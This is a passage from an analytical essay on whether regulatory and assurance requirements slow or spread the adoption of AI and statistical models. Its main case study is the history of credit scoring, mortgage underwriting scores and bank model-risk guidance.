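Buyers must also be able to trust the assurer. The UK government admits that the quality of the country's AI assurance services is "currently unclear", and cites a report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A hospital that cannot judge the quality of an AI program may also be unable to judge the quality of an auditor.

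### Requirements give way

Some people who expect rapid progress in AI think that assurance requirements will hold only while AI is weak or expensive. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors could use a sepsis predictor only after meetings, a contract, installation and training, but they can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

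Deregulation is another route. The forecasters expect AI companies to use very capable systems to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, and officials who rely on AI every day may become more willing to relax the rules. Competition between jurisdictions could also loosen them. If one state allows an AI service and its residents get cheaper care, neighbouring states will find a ban harder to defend. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes a related argument about defence, warning against slowing down while adversaries speed up.

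That essay accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but objects that their slowness "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that AI is a minor technology because courts still use old bail formulas. It does little to show that courts will soon replace them.

The 76% figure for using ChatGPT in clinical decisions is doubtful as a measure of doctors in general. According to PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet*, only 66% of doctors in the American Medical Association's 2024 survey had used AI in any capacity. The 76% therefore probably comes from an unrepresentative sample or a loosely worded question, though use has surely grown since the 2024 survey.

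Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that access is not the same as use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. The example partly weakens their argument, because use rose dramatically when OpenAI added a feature that selected the right model automatically. A better product ended the lag without any change in law or institutions.

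A more serious problem for this view, which could be called the erosion view, is that consumers can get around only some requirements. A patient can show a chatbot a photograph of a rash. A borrower can't have a chatbot approve his mortgage, but he can go to a lender that uses a better model. A defendant can't choose the tool that a judge consults. Consumer pressure should therefore be strongest in medical advice and weakest in criminal justice.

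### Five questions that separate the views

Even Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, accepts that regulation can "spur or inhibit" the spread of a technology. Akerlof's argument suggests when a standard will do each. Lenders learn from their own losses whether a credit score works, but a hospital may never learn which diagnoses its software missed, so it needs an outside guarantee more than a lender does. If the trust view is right, a standard should increase adoption more in medicine than in lending. Comparing use before and after a standard took effect would test this, as long as the technology did not improve at the same time.

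Repeal is a more direct test of whether a requirement is holding back adoption. If the proof view is right, use should rise soon after the repeal. If the complements view is right, little should change unless the money and the workflow are already in place. The test can mislead in two ways. Buyers may still demand the evidence that the law no longer requires, or legislators may repeal a rule only because everyone has started to ignore it, in which case use would rise around the time of the repeal but not because of it.

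The proof view and the trust view both imply that meeting a requirement leads to use, so an authorised product should sell. The small number of insurance claims for medical AI up to 2023 therefore counts against both and in favour of the complements view. Supporters of the trust view can reasonably answer that buyers were waiting for the missing outcome studies, but they would then have to show that products with good studies spread faster than products without them.

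A requirement may also lead developers to change the form of an AI tool instead of abandoning it. A company could drop a diagnostic program, or sell it as an adviser to a doctor who formally decides. A lender could give up on machine learning, or use it to choose the inputs for a simple formula. Anyone who counted only authorised products or complex models would conclude that AI was absent, even where it had only changed form. If requirements mostly change the form of AI, their main harm may be that institutions use a worse version of a tool, rather than that they go without.

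The AI Futures Project doubts that learning has any fixed speed limit, and points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months while self-driving cars took decades. But learning a task faster does not make it faster to prove that one has learned it. Even if an AI mastered a diagnosis from 100 examples, by the rule of three an outsider would still need thousands of cases to show that it very rarely fails. Simulation, older records or shared trials might shorten that test, if regulators and buyers accepted the results. Supporters of the complements view can concede all of this and still expect little effect on adoption.

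The table gives the answers that follow from each view in its plainest form. Many of its supporters would accept a milder one.

| Question | Proof view: requirements set the pace | Complements view: other constraints bind sooner | Trust view: assurance creates adoption | Erosion view: requirements give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a standard slow use or license it? | It slows use, most of all for complex models | It makes little difference | It licenses use, especially where buyers can't judge quality | It slows use only until AI is good and cheap enough |
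| Does removing a requirement bring use? | Yes, soon afterwards | Only where money, data and workflow are ready | No, and use may fall as buyers lose confidence | Use has often risen before the repeal |
| Does meeting a requirement bring use? | Yes, because the main obstacle has gone | Not without payment and reorganised work | Yes, if the evidence answers the buyer's doubts | Not much, because people already use unapproved tools |
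| Do requirements stop AI or steer it? | They stop it or keep old models in place | Payment and workflow shape it more than requirements do | They steer buyers towards certified products | They steer users towards general chatbots and lenient jurisdictions |
| Can proof be speeded up? | Only in part, because outcomes take time | Perhaps, but adoption would change little | Yes, with better standards and assurers, and adoption would rise | Yes, or people will stop waiting for it |

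## Did a legal standard slow credit scoring or spread it?

Credit scoring is nearly seventy years old, and an American law has set conditions on it for about fifty years. Scoring began before the law but spread mostly after it, so its history helps show whether a legal standard slows the adoption of a new kind of model or gives institutions a reason to use it.

In the 1930s the mail-order company Spiegel and a few banks and finance companies began to award credit applicants points for occupation, race, neighbourhood and other traits, but staff chose the points by judgement. Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, traces the statistical version to a 1941 report by David Durand, a doctoral student, for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Durand took instalment loans from several dozen lenders, divided them into good and bad, and looked for the traits that best separated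 the two groups of borrowers. The size of the down payment mattered more than income, and women were better risks than men. Other academics found this interesting, but lenders largely ignored it.

### How a scorecard works

A hypothetical lender has made 16 good loans for every bad one and has recorded three facts about each borrower. Of the good borrowers, 80% had a bank account when they applied, against 20% of the bad ones, so having an account multiplies an applicant's odds of repaying by 80/20 = 4, and lacking one multiplies them by 20/80 = 1/4. Two thirds of the good borrowers owned their homes, against one third of the bad ones, so owning a home doubles the odds and renting halves them. The same shares of good and bad borrowers had spent at least two years in the same job, so having done so also doubles the odds, and not having done so halves them.

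Clerks add more reliably than they multiply, so the lender converts the multipliers into points, with ten points for each doubling of the odds.

| Question | Better answer | Points | Worse answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Has one | 40 | Has none | 0 |
| Home | Owns | 20 | Rents | 0 |
| Current job | Two years or more | 20 | Less than two years | 0 |

An applicant with no points has odds of 16 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1, or an even chance of repaying. A score of *s* means odds of 2^(*s*/10) to 1, so 20 points means 4 to 1, 40 points means 16 to 1, and the maximum of 80 means 256 to 1. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,000, the lender needs more than ten good loans for each bad one to make a profit. The lender therefore sets the cut-off at 40, the lowest possible score with odds above 10 to 1.

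A homeowner with a new job and no bank account scores 20. On five loans to people like her, the lender would expect to earn a total of $400 from four and lose $1,000 on the fifth, so it refuses. It can explain the refusal by listing the questions on which she lost the most points, which were about her bank account and her time in her job. A tenant with a new job and a bank account scores 40 and gets the loan. An old-fashioned rule against lending to anyone in a new job would have excluded him despite his bank account.

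Adding up the points like this is right only if the three facts are unrelated to one another among good borrowers and among bad ones. Homeowners usually have bank accounts, so developers of real scorecards estimate all the weights together. The resulting weights can defy common sense. Poon's *What Lenders See* (2012) reproduces a sample card that Fair Isaac, now FICO, printed for its customers in 1977. Less than a year in a job earned 35 points, but one to four and a half years earned only 30. A lender using that card would in effect have had to tell some applicants that they had been in their jobs either too long or not long enough.

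### One reply to fifty letters

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956, after leaving the Stanford Research Institute, to apply mathematical methods from military planning to civilian business. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders, offering a device that would give the odds of an applicant repaying. The only reply came from a Missouri subsidiary of American Investment, then the fourth-largest finance company in the United States. The subsidiary had its first scorecards by 1958, and by 1969 Fair Isaac had built seven, covering American Investment's 800 offices.

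The other 49 lenders needed no one's permission to use a scorecard. Many credit managers believed that lending depended on judging an applicant's character, and Kiviat thinks this was partly why they resisted. The records were another obstacle. To build a scorecard, Fair Isaac needed records of loans that had already ended well or badly, and lenders kept those on handwritten cards. Its analysts, who had or nearly had doctorates, drove between loan offices, pulled closed accounts out of storerooms and photographed them. One told Poon that getting the data off paper was about 80% of the work on a project.

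The records then moved onto computers. Credit Data Corporation, a California credit bureau, computerised its Los Angeles files in 1965 and had 20 million Americans on its system by 1968. Some members of a congressional committee thought its president was joking when he told them the company could find any of those files in two minutes.

An internal history of Fair Isaac dates "a noticeable shift to a more positive attitude toward scoring" to about 1972, two years before Congress passed any law on the subject. A federal commission on consumer finance had, though, recommended scoring in 1972 as a way to make lending fairer and more competitive.

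### A standard that lenders could avoid

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, after hearings on how lenders treated women. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) describes lenders who demanded a male co-signer from single women, or counted only part of a working wife's wages. The first version banned discrimination based on sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave refused applicants the right to specific reasons for the refusal.

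Age was the difficult case. Some banks had been refusing or withdrawing credit based on age alone once customers turned 63 or 65, often because the life insurance that came with the account stopped then. But lenders argued that age helped to predict repayment. Congress let them keep using it in scoring systems that were "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", in the words of the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020).

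"Empirically derived" means that the weights come from the records of real borrowers instead of someone's opinion of who is reliable. The rest of the phrase covers how the developer builds and tests the system. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, explains both parts. According to BankersOnline's *What's The Score On Credit Scoring*, a 1996 guide for bank compliance staff, a lender must either build the system from its own files or validate it on its own lending experience, and the developer must follow recognised statistical principles. The regulation also calls for periodic revalidation. The Act forbids the system to take points away from elderly applicants because of their age, even if the data would justify it.

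This is a demanding assurance requirement, but it applies only to systems that use age. Regulation B allows a lender to treat any other scorecard as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's opinion, and a judgmental system does not have to be statistically sound. The invented scorecard above has no question about age, so a lender could have used it without validating it. A lender that found validation too expensive could avoid it by removing the question about age from the form, so the rule can hardly have slowed scoring much.

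The bans on using race and sex were harder to avoid because they covered every method of lending, and they could have made scores less accurate. Bill Fair told a Senate hearing that lenders should be free to use race, sex or anything else that helped to predict repayment. Earl Isaac, however, had already found a case in which leaving out race barely reduced accuracy. In about 1970 an executive at Household Finance said he felt that a black customer would not pay as well as an otherwise similar white one. Isaac had his staff build one scorecard with race and one without, and the two gave the same results for Household's customers. Poon points out, though, that Household may have lent only to black customers who closely resembled its best white ones.

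### A defence against lawsuits

The Act spread scoring more through the threat of lawsuits than through its statistical standard. Ritter explains that a lender can violate Regulation B without intending to. If a practice has a worse effect on a protected group, the lender must show that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even then, the practice may be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the same need. The 1976 amendments also raised the ceiling on punitive damages in a class action from $100,000 to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was less, according to the agency memos in the White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976).

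A loan officer who relied on experience would have struggled to prove that his habits predicted default. A lender with a scorecard had the statistics on file before anyone sued, and could show that it had asked every applicant the same questions and given the same points for the same answers. In 1976 *Banking*, the magazine of the American Bankers Association, told banks that had many consumer loans but did not use credit scoring that "you had better start doing so – fast, and well". But in the accompanying article, a lawyer warned that a badly designed scorecard could also lead to a lawsuit.

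Robert Sanderson, who joined Fair Isaac around 1970, told Poon in 2004 that the Act had been "a real benefit to Fair Isaac" because it forced some reluctant lenders to adopt scoring so that they could show they were consistent. The company had not expected to benefit. Its arguments had been used by its customers, especially the retailer Montgomery Ward, which had 26 of its scorecards, to oppose restrictions on what a scoring system could consider. Sanderson was speaking almost thirty years later, but his account agrees with the advice banks were getting in 1976.

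The law required lenders to justify human decisions as well as scorecards, and scorecards met this requirement more easily than a loan officer's unrecorded judgement did. The trust view doesn't quite describe this process, because lenders could already judge a scorecard by their own losses. A requirement that applied only to models would have slowed the spread of scorecards, since lenders could have avoided it by leaving the decision to a person.

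The threat of a lawsuit probably mattered most to mid-sized lenders. A scorecard is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to use on one more application. If a scorecard costs $60,000 and saves $2 in staff time on each application, it pays for itself after 30,000 applications. If the lender also expects it to prevent $20,000 in legal costs, it pays for itself after 20,000. The law then changes the decision only for lenders that expect between 20,000 and 30,000 applications over the scorecard's life, because larger lenders would have bought one anyway and smaller ones still would not.

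The duty to give reasons also brought scoring unwelcome attention. Fair Isaac had designed a code that lenders could use to explain refusals, and one of its explanations caused such offence that it led to a bill against judging card applicants by where they lived. Bill Fair testified at the bill's 1979 hearing that lenders used scoring in 20 to 30% of credit decisions. That is a vendor's estimate, and there is no matching figure for 1974, so it can't show how much of the growth came after the Act. But lenders were still making most decisions without a score two years after the full list of banned grounds took effect, so the Act had not made scoring unavoidable.

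The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers had scoring systems by the end of the 1970s. This seems to describe much wider use, but the two claims are compatible because a large lender could own a system and use it for only some of its loans, and thousands of smaller lenders had none.

Legal certainty came in 1997, almost forty years after lenders began buying scorecards. That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised that two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so a bank that decides purely by score may treat them differently. Poon calls this the first definitive sign that a score was a legitimate ground for distinguishing between borrowers.

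### Computers and credit cards

Scoring might have spread in the 1970s and 1980s without any law. Computers became cheaper, and credit bureaus put their files into standard codes that a statistical program could read. General-purpose credit cards also created a huge number of small lending decisions. Kiviat cites figures showing that about 16% of American households had such a card in 1970 and 68% in 1998. In the early 1970s, Bank of America staff took about a week to decide on each card application, reading credit reports and sometimes telephoning employers. That process would have been hard to keep up at a bank that wanted millions of cardholders.

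Card companies also wanted to send offers to people who had not applied, a demand that had little to do with discrimination law. Scorecards that depended on an application form could not be used for this, so the companies needed scores calculated purely from credit bureau records. The first modern FICO score of this kind appeared in 1989.

The Federal Reserve could not separate these causes when Congress asked it to measure how scoring had affected the supply of credit. It could not compare lending before and after scoring, because scoring had spread decades earlier, amid many other economic changes, and lenders had kept most of their own studies private. It concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, but admitted that this conclusion was only suggestive.

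### The same law and a twenty-year wait

Mortgages help to separate the effect of the law from that of the technology. Mortgage lenders relied on human underwriters until the mid-1990s, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had covered them from the start and the Fair Housing Act had banned racial discrimination in home loans since 1968. If the fear of lawsuits had been enough to make lenders adopt scoring, mortgage lenders should have been among the first to use it.

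*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, gives several reasons for the delay. Many lenders doubted that a credit score could predict mortgage default, since a borrower's decision to stop paying depends heavily on whether the house is still worth more than the debt. Defaults are also rare, so a reliable model needs the records of many loans. Some companies tried to program computers with experienced underwriters' rules. These systems were fast and consistent, but they copied human decisions without testing whether those decisions were good, and by 1995 people in the industry seriously questioned the systems' accuracy.

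The change came from Freddie Mac, a company created by Congress that buys mortgages from lenders so that they can lend again. Its analysts had found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to lose their homes to foreclosure as those with scores above 660. In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to the lenders it bought from, encouraging them to give applicants above 660 a basic review, review those between 620 and 660 more comprehensively, and be cautious with those below 620. A score of 720 or more could make up for debt payments somewhat above the usual limits. Freddie Mac's larger rival, Fannie Mae, recommended the same cut-offs within a few months.

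Freddie Mac also produced a one-page scorecard for a programme that helped people with modest incomes to buy homes. A loan with 15 or fewer units of risk was acceptable. A borrower whose debt payments took more than half her income received 30 units, but a credit score above 790 removed 16, leaving an acceptable 14. Another borrower with much lighter debts but a credit score of 640 had 17 units, which was too many.

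The company compared this scorecard with its own underwriters on loans it had bought from one large lender. Staff scored 700 of the loans in a few hours, while the underwriters took six months to review about 1,000. The scorecard and the underwriters each accepted roughly half of the loans as good enough to buy, but often not the same ones. Over the first three years of the loans, those the scorecard had rejected had nine times the rate of late payment and nearly three times the foreclosure rate of those it had accepted. Loans that the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved.

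That is unusually direct evidence that a model was better than the people it replaced, although it comes from a single lender's loans. It can hardly have persuaded Freddie Mac to write its July 1995 letter, because three years of results from loans bought after 1994 were not yet available. Freddie Mac had relied on models fitted to older loans.

Freddie Mac then built a scorecard into a program called Loan Prospector, which it tested with lenders in 1994 and released in 1995. If the program returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. Lenders could not inspect the secret formula, but they had less need to validate it because Freddie Mac promised to buy the loans it approved. Few buyers of AI get such an offer. Some lenders also ran applications through the program for loans they did not intend to sell to Freddie Mac, because an acceptance showed that the loan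 met the standards of the main market.

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) compares early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, in the same postcode area. Loan Prospector had statistical rules from the beginning, while the early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the old manual guidelines. Lenders tended to choose the program of whichever company they already sold loans to, so the choice probably had little to do with their borrowers. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of having a computer apply the old ones.

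Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. The new rules put less weight on the share of income spent on debt payments, because it had predicted default poorly in the data. Some borrowers gained approval with payments of up to 72% of their income, when the usual limit was 36%. House prices also rose faster in areas where early users of Loan Prospector had more of the market. An increase of one standard deviation in their market share added 1.8% to prices over three years.

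The time savings were smaller. Automated underwriting cut the average wait between application and closing by about four days, and by more for applicants the lender refused. Foote and colleagues found a larger drop of about ten business days for people refinancing a mortgage, but they compared the years before 1995 with recent ones, and lenders had computerised much else in between.

Lenders adopted the programs gradually, even with Freddie Mac's promise to buy. Adoption sped up in 1998, when falling interest rates brought a rush of refinancing and lenders had more applications than their underwriters could handle. Foote and colleagues concluded that the new technology did not materially affect house prices, partly because prices did not jump when the programs came out. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that most lenders were not yet using them, and that the later rise in use follows the rise in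 national house prices more closely. By 2023, lenders were using Freddie Mac's or Fannie Mae's program for about two thirds of new American mortgages.

Securitisation, in which a firm pools loans and sells investors a share of the repayments, helped make mortgage scores hard to do without, though it came too late to explain the first scorecards. When Wall Street firms began pooling large numbers of riskier mortgages in the early 2000s, the agencies that rated those pools wanted a simple measure of each borrower's quality, and the FICO score provided one. The scores predicted losses badly when house prices fell, because the developers had fitted them to years without such a fall.

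## Why lenders still use simple and old models

For nearly thirty years, until 2026, lenders that sold mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to score borrowers with one model, now called Classic FICO. Bank supervision and the duty to explain refusals both favour formulas that people can read, so either might have kept old models in use. Newer models may also have offered lenders too little benefit to justify switching.

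### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard for car loans with a machine-learning model that combines 300 facts about each applicant. It first enters the model in its inventory, a record of every model in development or use. According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, the bank should then judge the model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. A model that approves most of the bank's car loans needs a thorough review. For a minor model, the bank may only have to list it and watch for signs that it has become important.

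Reviewers next assess conceptual soundness, which covers the choice of data, the assumptions and the method. They can check whether each weight in a scorecard makes sense, but not when a model has 300 inputs that interact. For such a model, the guidance allows other evidence, such as measures of which inputs most affect the results or a comparison with another model.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 3% of 20,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 600 defaults. If 720 default, the excess is 120, or 20%. Chance would typically move the total by about √(20,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 24, so an excess five times as large means that something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed. With only 500 loans, the bank would expect 15 defaults, and 18 would be unremarkable, although that is also a 20% excess. Small lenders therefore learn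 much less from their own results. Borrowers also tend to default together in a recession, which makes even the large sample less informative than this calculation suggests.

Independent challenge, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", should continue throughout the process. The challengers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. After launch, the bank monitors whether customers, products or markets have changed since it built the model. It can see a change in the mix of applicants within weeks, but a change in how they repay takes much longer to show.

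These steps allow machine learning but make it more expensive, because the guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models. A bank that can get nearly the same predictions from a scorecard avoids some of that work.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the Consumer Bankers Association had complained about. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two.

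| | SR 11-7 (April 2011) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general, if they apply theories or assumptions to produce estimates | Only complex methods, so simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them are out |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first, though one of the three agencies later set $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion |
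| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing its outcomes |
| Ignoring the guidance | Formally allowed, but the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Did not yet exist in their present form | Excluded |

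Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The new text also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it, provided the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

These changes address most of the bankers' complaints. They also allow a rough test of the proof view. If the old guidance was what held back complex credit models, they should now spread, especially among banks below $30 billion. Fewer than eight months have passed, too little time to build a model, launch it and see many loans go bad. Even later, the test will be imperfect, because supervisors can still act against a bank whose neglect of its models is unsafe.

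There are two reasons to doubt that SR 11-7 explains much of lenders' reliance on old models. Classic FICO became the mortgage standard in the late 1990s, more than a decade before the letter. The letter also applied only to banks, but large nonbank mortgage lenders such as Rocket Mortgage and United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM) used Classic FICO too. The letter may have discouraged banks from replacing their models, but it can't be why lenders chose those models in the first place.

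Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative AI, despite its exclusion. When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on how banks should manage AI models. The request was still at the planning stage in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework for its own examiners in November.

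That framework covers generative and agentic AI in credit decisions, among other uses, and calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to focus on the consequences of a failure and how much authority the bank has given the system, rather than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It suggests adapting the usual validation methods to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor keeps updating.

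Banks have so far mostly kept generative AI out of material financial decisions. In a May 2026 report summarised by Law360, the OCC found that banks used it mainly for productivity and customer service, and said that they "may consider expanding" its use to these decisions. No supervisor required a specific validation procedure for these systems at the time, so such a requirement can't have held banks back. But the OCC also listed poor explainability and unsettled validation methods among the systems' problems. A bank may hesitate because it doesn't know what evidence an examiner will want, much as Stern found with the pioneers of new medical devices.

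### Giving reasons when the inputs interact

Lenders of every size must give refused applicants specific reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. A scorecard makes specific reasons easy to give, because the points she loses on one question don't depend on her other answers.

Many machine-learning models lack that property. Suppose a model estimates the following risks of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%.

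| | No recent loan | Recent loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low card balances | 4% | 5% |
| High card balances | 6% | 15% |

An applicant with high balances and a recent loan has a risk of 15%. With lower balances her risk would be 5%, and without the recent loan it would be 6%. These reductions of ten and nine percentage points add up to 19, but her risk is only 11 points higher than that of someone with neither problem. Most of the added risk comes from the combination, which is hard to express in a list of separate reasons.

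A common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Starting from 4%, high balances add two points if they come first and ten if they come second, an average of six. The recent loan adds one point if it comes first and nine if it comes second, an average of five. The two averages sum to the total increase of 11 points. Her balances have the larger average, so the lender would name them as the main reason.

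The ranking depends on which approved customer she is compared with. If that customer also has a recent loan but has low balances, only her balances count against her, whereas a comparison with someone who has high balances and no recent loan leaves only her loan. The ranking also doesn't show that fixing either problem would have been enough. With 300 facts the calculation becomes much harder, and if twenty of them measure card debt in slightly different ways, each may look unimportant even though card debt was the real reason. A lender can group such facts, or restrict the model so that more debt never improves a score, but it then has to defend those choices too.

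The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted the duty to give reasons strictly in two circulars. In 2022 it advised that a lender could not excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In 2023 it added that a lender should not tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item was not the actual reason. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B and doesn't depend on the circulars.

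Upstart's lending model uses 1,600 inputs, so the duty does not prevent lenders from using complex models. The duty seems more likely to affect which complex model a lender builds, and to favour a scorecard when a more complex model predicts only slightly better.

### How much accuracy is at stake

Lenders often judge a credit score by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as a better risk than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A rise from 0.80 to 0.81 means the score ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly.

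Ranking more pairs of borrowers correctly can be worth a lot to a large lender, but only where it changes a decision. If both borrowers in a pair are well above the cut-off, the lender would approve them under either model. Improvements close to the cut-off matter most, and the AUC does not show where they fall. The cost of explaining and testing a model easily outweighs a gain as slight as the one FICO found over regression.

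Evidence about the newest mortgage scores comes largely from interested parties. FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 are competing to replace Classic FICO. The three big American credit bureaus own the company behind VantageScore. Both models use rent payments, where records exist, and "trended" data, which show how a borrower's debts have changed over time. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), which FICO commissioned, found that FICO 10T predicted better than VantageScore 4.0 on every measure and type of mortgage tested, but VantageScore's chief executive has called his company's model more predictive.

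Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had assessed the scores themselves in 2021. According to FICO, the results became public only in February 2026, after a trade group obtained them through a freedom-of-information request, so for more than four years lenders could not read the evidence the government had relied on.

### Eight years to change a mortgage score

Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), began reconsidering Classic FICO in 2014, according to the two companies' *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). In 2018, the Credit Score Competition Act required the FHFA to set up a process for validating new scores. The agency approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T in October 2022, after what the companies describe as extensive testing.

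Even after the new scores were approved, lenders and investors wanted to see how each would have rated old loans with known outcomes before they used it. In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore figures for tens of millions of loans. They agreed terms with FICO for the equivalent data only in December 2025, and published it in July 2026.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned to switch credit score models in the last quarter of 2025. They dropped that date in January 2025 because the industry had asked for more time, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. On 8 July, FHFA director Bill Pulte announced that lenders could use VantageScore "effective today". Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* reports that lenders still could not use it four months later because they were waiting for the companies to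 publish a price grid for the new score.

The grid sets each loan's upfront fee based partly on the borrower's credit score. A score of 700 from one model may not mean the same risk as a 700 from another, so a new model normally needs its own fees. On a $300,000 mortgage, a difference of half a percentage point in the fee is $1,500.

Adopting new scores also meant changing software. Under the original plan, every loan would have carried both new scores. The 2025 order instead let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore, and kept the existing rules on credit reports, partly to reduce the cost and complexity of the change. Even so, the companies had to update their underwriting and delivery systems, and software vendors had to update their products to match.

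On 22 April 2026 the FHFA announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept loans with VantageScore credit scores from approved lenders, of which there were 21 according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. The limited launch was meant to test whether the systems worked from application to sale, and the number of lenders later rose to 50. On 4 September FHFA Director Pulte opened the score to all lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

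| Stage for VantageScore 4.0 | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to October 2022 | 4 years 5 months | Setting up the validation process, then testing |
| October 2022 to July 2024 | 1 year 9 months | Collecting and publishing scores for old loans |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | 1 year | Preparation by the industry, and a postponement |
| July 2025 to April 2026 | 9 months | Price grid, new rules and systems |
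| April to September 2026 | 4 months | Limited launch |

A little over half of the eight years passed before the approval. Much of that time went into designing a procedure and inviting applications, so it is weaker evidence for the proof view than it appears. If Congress had simply told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2018 to accept the new scores, the later work might still have taken nearly four years.

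The data release was partly an assurance requirement, because it let investors and lenders check the scores for themselves. Counting it as one raises the share of the time spent on proof to about three quarters. But the delay had little to do with the difficulty of proving anything. The loans were old and their outcomes known, so nobody had to wait for borrowers to default. The companies blame the delay on contracts, data processing and testing.

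FICO 10T is a clearer example because it passed validation at the same time as VantageScore, so validation can't explain why its rollout is two years behind. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) lists the first loans from pilot lenders in December 2027, a limited launch in April 2028 and general use in September 2028. The data for FICO 10T also came out two years after VantageScore's, and for both scores the gap between publishing the data and opening to all lenders is 26 months. The gaps match partly because the FHFA copied the earlier sequence, and the FICO 10T dates are only targets.

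Many lenders already used the newer scores for loans that they did not sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, according to Inman, so the two companies' Classic FICO requirement clearly constrained lenders on the loans they did sell. The requirement probably affected who got a mortgage less than the score's age suggests, because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own underwriting programs already considered trended data and rent payments. Since November 2025, Fannie Mae's program has not required a minimum credit score. The old score remained in use, especially for pricing, while the models that judged whether a borrower qualified were updated.

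### What happened once lenders could choose

Uptake was quick but uneven. Finkelstein (2026), in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*, reports that on 14 August, while the launch was still limited, more than 30% of the loans that UWM and Rocket each sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac carried a VantageScore. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, gives VantageScore's own figures of 5% of securitised mortgages in September and more than 20% in October. These two figures are consistent with each other, because the value of VantageScore loans rose by 171% while total lending fell by 29%, which multiplies the share by about 3.8 (2.71/0.71). They fit less well with an earlier report of more than 9% for May to August, unless the two series count different loans.

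A higher figure, 37%, is the share of applications going through Fannie Mae's program in September that had a VantageScore attached. Lenders can request both scores and then use only one, so this measures how often they tried VantageScore rather than how often they relied on it.

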